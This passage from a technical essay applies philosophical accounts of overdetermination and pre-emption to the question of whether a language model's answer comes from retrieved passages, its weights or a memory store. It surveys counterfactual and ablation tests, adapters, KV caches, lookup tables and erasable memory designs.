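Philosophers have studied overlap for decades as redundant causation. Schaffer's *Overdetermining Causes* (2003) uses David Lewis's terms for its two forms, overdetermination and pre-emption. In overdetermination, the causes are on a par, as when two rocks hit a window at the same moment and each would have broken it. In pre-emption, only one of the potential causes produces the effect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) gives the example of Suzy and Billy, who both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it, and Billy's flies through the space where the bottle stood.

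A model that answers "1889" with the guide in its prompt may be copying the date from the guide while its weights contribute nothing, or the guide and the weights may both raise the probability of "1889". Accuracy with and without each source can be the same in both cases.

Philosophers also disagree about what to say when two causes really are equal. A simple counterfactual test implies that neither rock broke the window individually, and that only the two throws together did. Schaffer argues that each throw is a cause, partly because each explains the broken window and a court would blame each thrower. He also discusses Louis Loeb's case of someone who recalls a name just as a friend whispers it, and agrees with Loeb that this still counts as remembering. A tester can avoid the dispute by reporting that each source was sufficient and that removing both removes the answer, which is accurate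 on either view. Anyone correcting a wrong date would also know from this report that they have to correct it in both places.

Pre-emption is easier to detect if we know the intermediate steps. Without Suzy's throw, the bottle would still have shattered, because Billy's rock would have hit it. But if we remove her throw and also hold fixed that Billy's rock never hit the bottle, the bottle survives, which shows that her throw was the cause.

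A researcher with access to a model's internal states could try the same thing. With the guide present, she would record the activity of the components that recall facts from the weights. She would then remove the guide and force those components to repeat the recorded activity. If "1889" disappears, but returns once the components are no longer held to that activity, the weights were probably only a backup. This test depends on knowing which components recall facts, and researchers can identify them only roughly.

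A model's components may have back-ups too. In *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, Mueller (2024) describes attention heads that take over when researchers switch off the heads that normally do a job. He recommends testing combinations of components, and activating a component where it is normally inactive as well as removing it where it is active. For whole sources, the single-source arm serves as the activation test. When he wrote, researchers had found pre-emption in large language models but not simultaneous overdetermination.

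### Altering a source instead of removing it

Lewis later proposed testing causes by altering them slightly. Suppose a major and a sergeant both shout "Advance!" and the soldiers advance. If the major had shouted something else, the soldiers would have obeyed the new order, but changing the sergeant's order would have made no difference. The major's order was therefore the cause.

In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) alter retrieved passages in much the same way. They find a value, usually a date, that appears in both the answer and the passages, replace it throughout the passages with a false one, and ask the question again. They label the claim contextual if the model gives the false value and parametric if it repeats the original. Across six open models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, between 1.2% and 15.7% of the labeled claims were parametric. Between 19% and 24%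 of records had no label because the new answer contained neither value.

An early version of the test changed the passages but not their titles. A model could take the year from a heading such as "2016 Summer Olympics" and appear to answer from memory. Correcting this roughly halved the measured rates.

The important claims for overlap are those the model could have made without the passages. Qwen2.5-7B could produce the original value unaided for 220 claims, but it followed the altered passage on 191 of them. So a model's ability to produce a fact unaided is poor evidence that it answered from its weights. Abbas and colleagues' best detector measures how much the passages change the model's probabilities at the disputed value. Its AUC on Qwen2.5-7B fell from 0.776 overall to 0.651 on the claims the model could make unaided. They conclude that the detector responds to what the model could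 already produce rather than what it used to answer.

The 191 claims don't prove that the passages supplied the original answers either, because a conflict test can't show which source the model uses when the passage and the weights agree. In about a quarter of its records, Qwen2.5-14B gave the altered value as its answer but also stated the original one and objected to the source. Its weights clearly contributed to those responses, even though the passage supplied the altered value.

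The size of the alteration matters too. Critics of Lewis's theory point out that a large enough change to the sergeant's order, such as shouting something different before the major speaks, would also affect the soldiers. The theory therefore needs a limit on how large a change counts. Abbas and colleagues ran into a similar problem when they varied how far they moved the dates:

| Change to the date | Parametric claims, Qwen2.5-7B | Parametric claims, Qwen2.5-14B |
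|---|---|---|
| 2 to 5 years | 4.6% | 8.5% |
| 18 to 40 years | 8.2% | 13.3% |
| 120 to 200 years | 16.3% | 17.6% |

The models gave the altered date less often when it was implausible, so changing 1889 to 1887 tests ordinary use better than changing it to 1712. The tester should report the size of the change with the result.

### When an answer needs two sources

Suppose a page in the search index says that the Orvane Reading Room opened in the same year as the Eiffel Tower. A user asks when the reading room opened, and the model answers "1889". The page doesn't contain that date, and the weights contain nothing about the reading room, so the answer needs both the page and the Eiffel Tower's opening year from the weights.

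To test what the page contributes, the tester changes "the Eiffel Tower" to "the first modern Olympic Games". The answer should become 1896. To test what the weights contribute, the tester names an event that the model can't date closed-book. If the model fails, but succeeds when the prompt also supplies the date, it failed because it couldn't recall the date from its weights.

An answer can also depend on a source that supplies none of its premises. The model may find the right page using a search term that came from its weights, or a passage may help it recall a fact that the passage doesn't state. To test for the second case, the tester can substitute another page on the same subject that also lacks the fact. If the model still gives the same answer, it needed a reminder of the subject rather than that particular page.

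It often helps to divide an answer into claims and test them separately. Suppose the assistant replies, "The Orvane Reading Room opened in 1889, and its librarian is Tessaly Brandt."

| Claim | What the tester changes | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| The room opened in the same year as the tower | The page names the Olympic Games instead | The date becomes 1896 | Retrieved page |
| That year was 1889 | The page names an event the model can't date | The model can't give the right year | Weights |
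| The librarian is Tessaly Brandt | The tester deletes the saved note | The name disappears | Memory store |

Each claim in the reply has one source, although the reply as a whole has three. Abbas and colleagues found that detection also works better on the disputed value than on the whole sentence. Comparing probabilities with and without the passages gave an average AUC of 0.79 at the disputed value and 0.67 to 0.70 over the whole sentence, where most of the words carry no information about the source.

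Islam, Atanasova and Augenstein (2025), in *Multi-Step Knowledge Interaction Analysis via Rank-2 Subspace Disentanglement*, estimate how much each word of an explanation draws on the context and how much on the model's own knowledge. They learn one direction in the hidden states for each source. If a state measures 3 along the context direction and 1 along the knowledge direction, the shares are 75% and 25%. On three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, explanations drew on both sources, but slightly more on the model's own knowledge. Sequences with hallucinations drew far more on the model's knowledge than on the context. The two shares always add up to 100%, so the method assigns them even to a word such as "the", which needs neither source. The shares are better for comparing parts of an explanation than for establishing what caused a word.

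When an agent works in steps, a tester can't conclude that the first step caused the final answer just because each step caused the next. Mueller illustrates why with a hiker who sees a boulder rolling towards him and ducks. The boulder made him duck, and ducking saved his life, but the boulder didn't save his life. Similarly, an agent asked when the Eiffel Tower opened may recall the architect's name from its weights, use it as a search term, and find a page that gives the date. If a plain search for "Eiffel Tower opening" would have found the same page, the date didn't depend on the architect's name. To find out, the tester has to rerun the task with the plain query and check whether the final answer changes.

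### Storage that crosses the categories

The four kinds of memory differ in where they are stored, how long they last and how information is written to them. Some systems combine properties of more than one kind. An adapter, for example, is a small set of added weights that an operator can load and unload like a file.

| Storage | Location | Persistence | Write path | Possible ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
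| Per-user fine-tuning | An adapter, or a separate copy of the model | Until someone deletes or retrains it | Training on the user's data | Unload the adapter, or return to the base model |
| Prompt or skill trained into the weights | The main weights | Until someone retrains the model | Training the model to behave as it did with the text | Compare with the model from before that training |
| Weights updated during use | Adjustable weights inside the model | Until a reset | Update rules that run as the model reads | Turn updates off, or restore the starting weights |
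| Trained KV cache | Keys and values in a saved file | Until someone deletes it | Training the keys and values to stand in for a text | Run without the file |
| Built-in lookup table | A table inside the model | Until someone edits or retrains it | Training | Delete the table or block its output |

Emptying the prompt removes only one of these, the trained cache, and only if the software treats the cache as part of the prompt. Tang (2025), in *Understanding Parametric Knowledge Injection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, studies systems that encode retrieved documents as adapters. In these systems, a document is external memory until the system retrieves it, and then it reaches the model through the model's weights. Training an adapter can also change a model's style, so a good control is an adapter trained on unrelated text.

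A skill trained into the main weights is harder to isolate, because uninstalling the skill file no longer removes the procedure. Most users of a commercial model also can't get the version from before that training for comparison.

*Memory for Large Language Models* (Zhoubian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists several designs that update weights during use, including Titans and TTT-E2E. In these designs, the same text can affect an answer through both the updated weights and the context, so the tester has to restore the starting weights and remove the text from the context.

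Removing a passage from an ordinary KV cache may also leave some of its influence behind, because the cached states of later words may already reflect it. *Memory as a cache* (2026) avoids this with a memory that, once a block of text is deleted, is exactly what it would have been if the model had never encoded that block. In tests on models with 160 million to 1.5 billion parameters, exact recall of a planted item ranged from 3% to 82% before deletion, depending on the setting, and was at most 0.3% afterwards.

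A lookup table is easy to remove, but the model may not be using it. In designs such as Engram, the last few tokens determine which entries the model reads, and the model adjusts the result to the context before using it, as *FactorEngram* (2026) explains. *Think Twice* (2026) describes two models that learned to keep the gates on their tables almost closed. In one of them, the table contributed practically nothing to predictions of ordinary prose, since deleting it changed the prediction error only from 0.733898 to 0.733894 bits per byte.

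Other designs keep facts out of the main weights so that they can be deleted. *Auditing Forgetting in Limited Memory Language Models* (2026) tested a model that looks facts up in a database. Across 12,228 deletions, the model produced the deleted answer from its weights only 0.11% of the time. It still answered some questions correctly using other database entries, so a tester has to check for copies of the deleted fact.

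*Kathleen Remembers* (Fountzoulas, 2026) describes a small architecture in which a stored fact's contribution can be calculated exactly. It adds a "notebook" to a model that reads text one byte at a time. The notebook is a list of 2,048 numbers, and the model stores each fact by adding a pattern to it. The model adds the notebook's output to the scores that its other parts give each possible next byte. Subtracting a fact's pattern from the notebook therefore removes exactly what that fact contributed to the scores.

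In a test with five invented facts in each text, recall was 82.5% before any erasure. Erasing one fact reduced its recall to 4.3%, close to the 3.8% expected from guessing, while recall of the other four was 84.1%. To find which fact a byte came from, Fountzoulas erased each fact in turn and looked for the largest drop in that byte's score. This identified the correct fact for every byte that the model got right.

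Because the facts' contributions to a score add up, the change in score from removing a fact equals its Shapley value, and there is no shared credit to divide. But removing a fact may not change the answer. If the notebook holds two copies of a fact, erasing one lowers the correct byte's score but may still leave it the highest, so a test of the output alone can miss that copy's contribution.

The erasure experiments used models with about 0.2 million parameters, and an 8-billion-parameter model is about 40,000 times that size. The largest model in the paper had 3.4 million parameters. The notebook also added little when Fountzoulas attached it to a model of about 3 million parameters that works with words instead of bytes.
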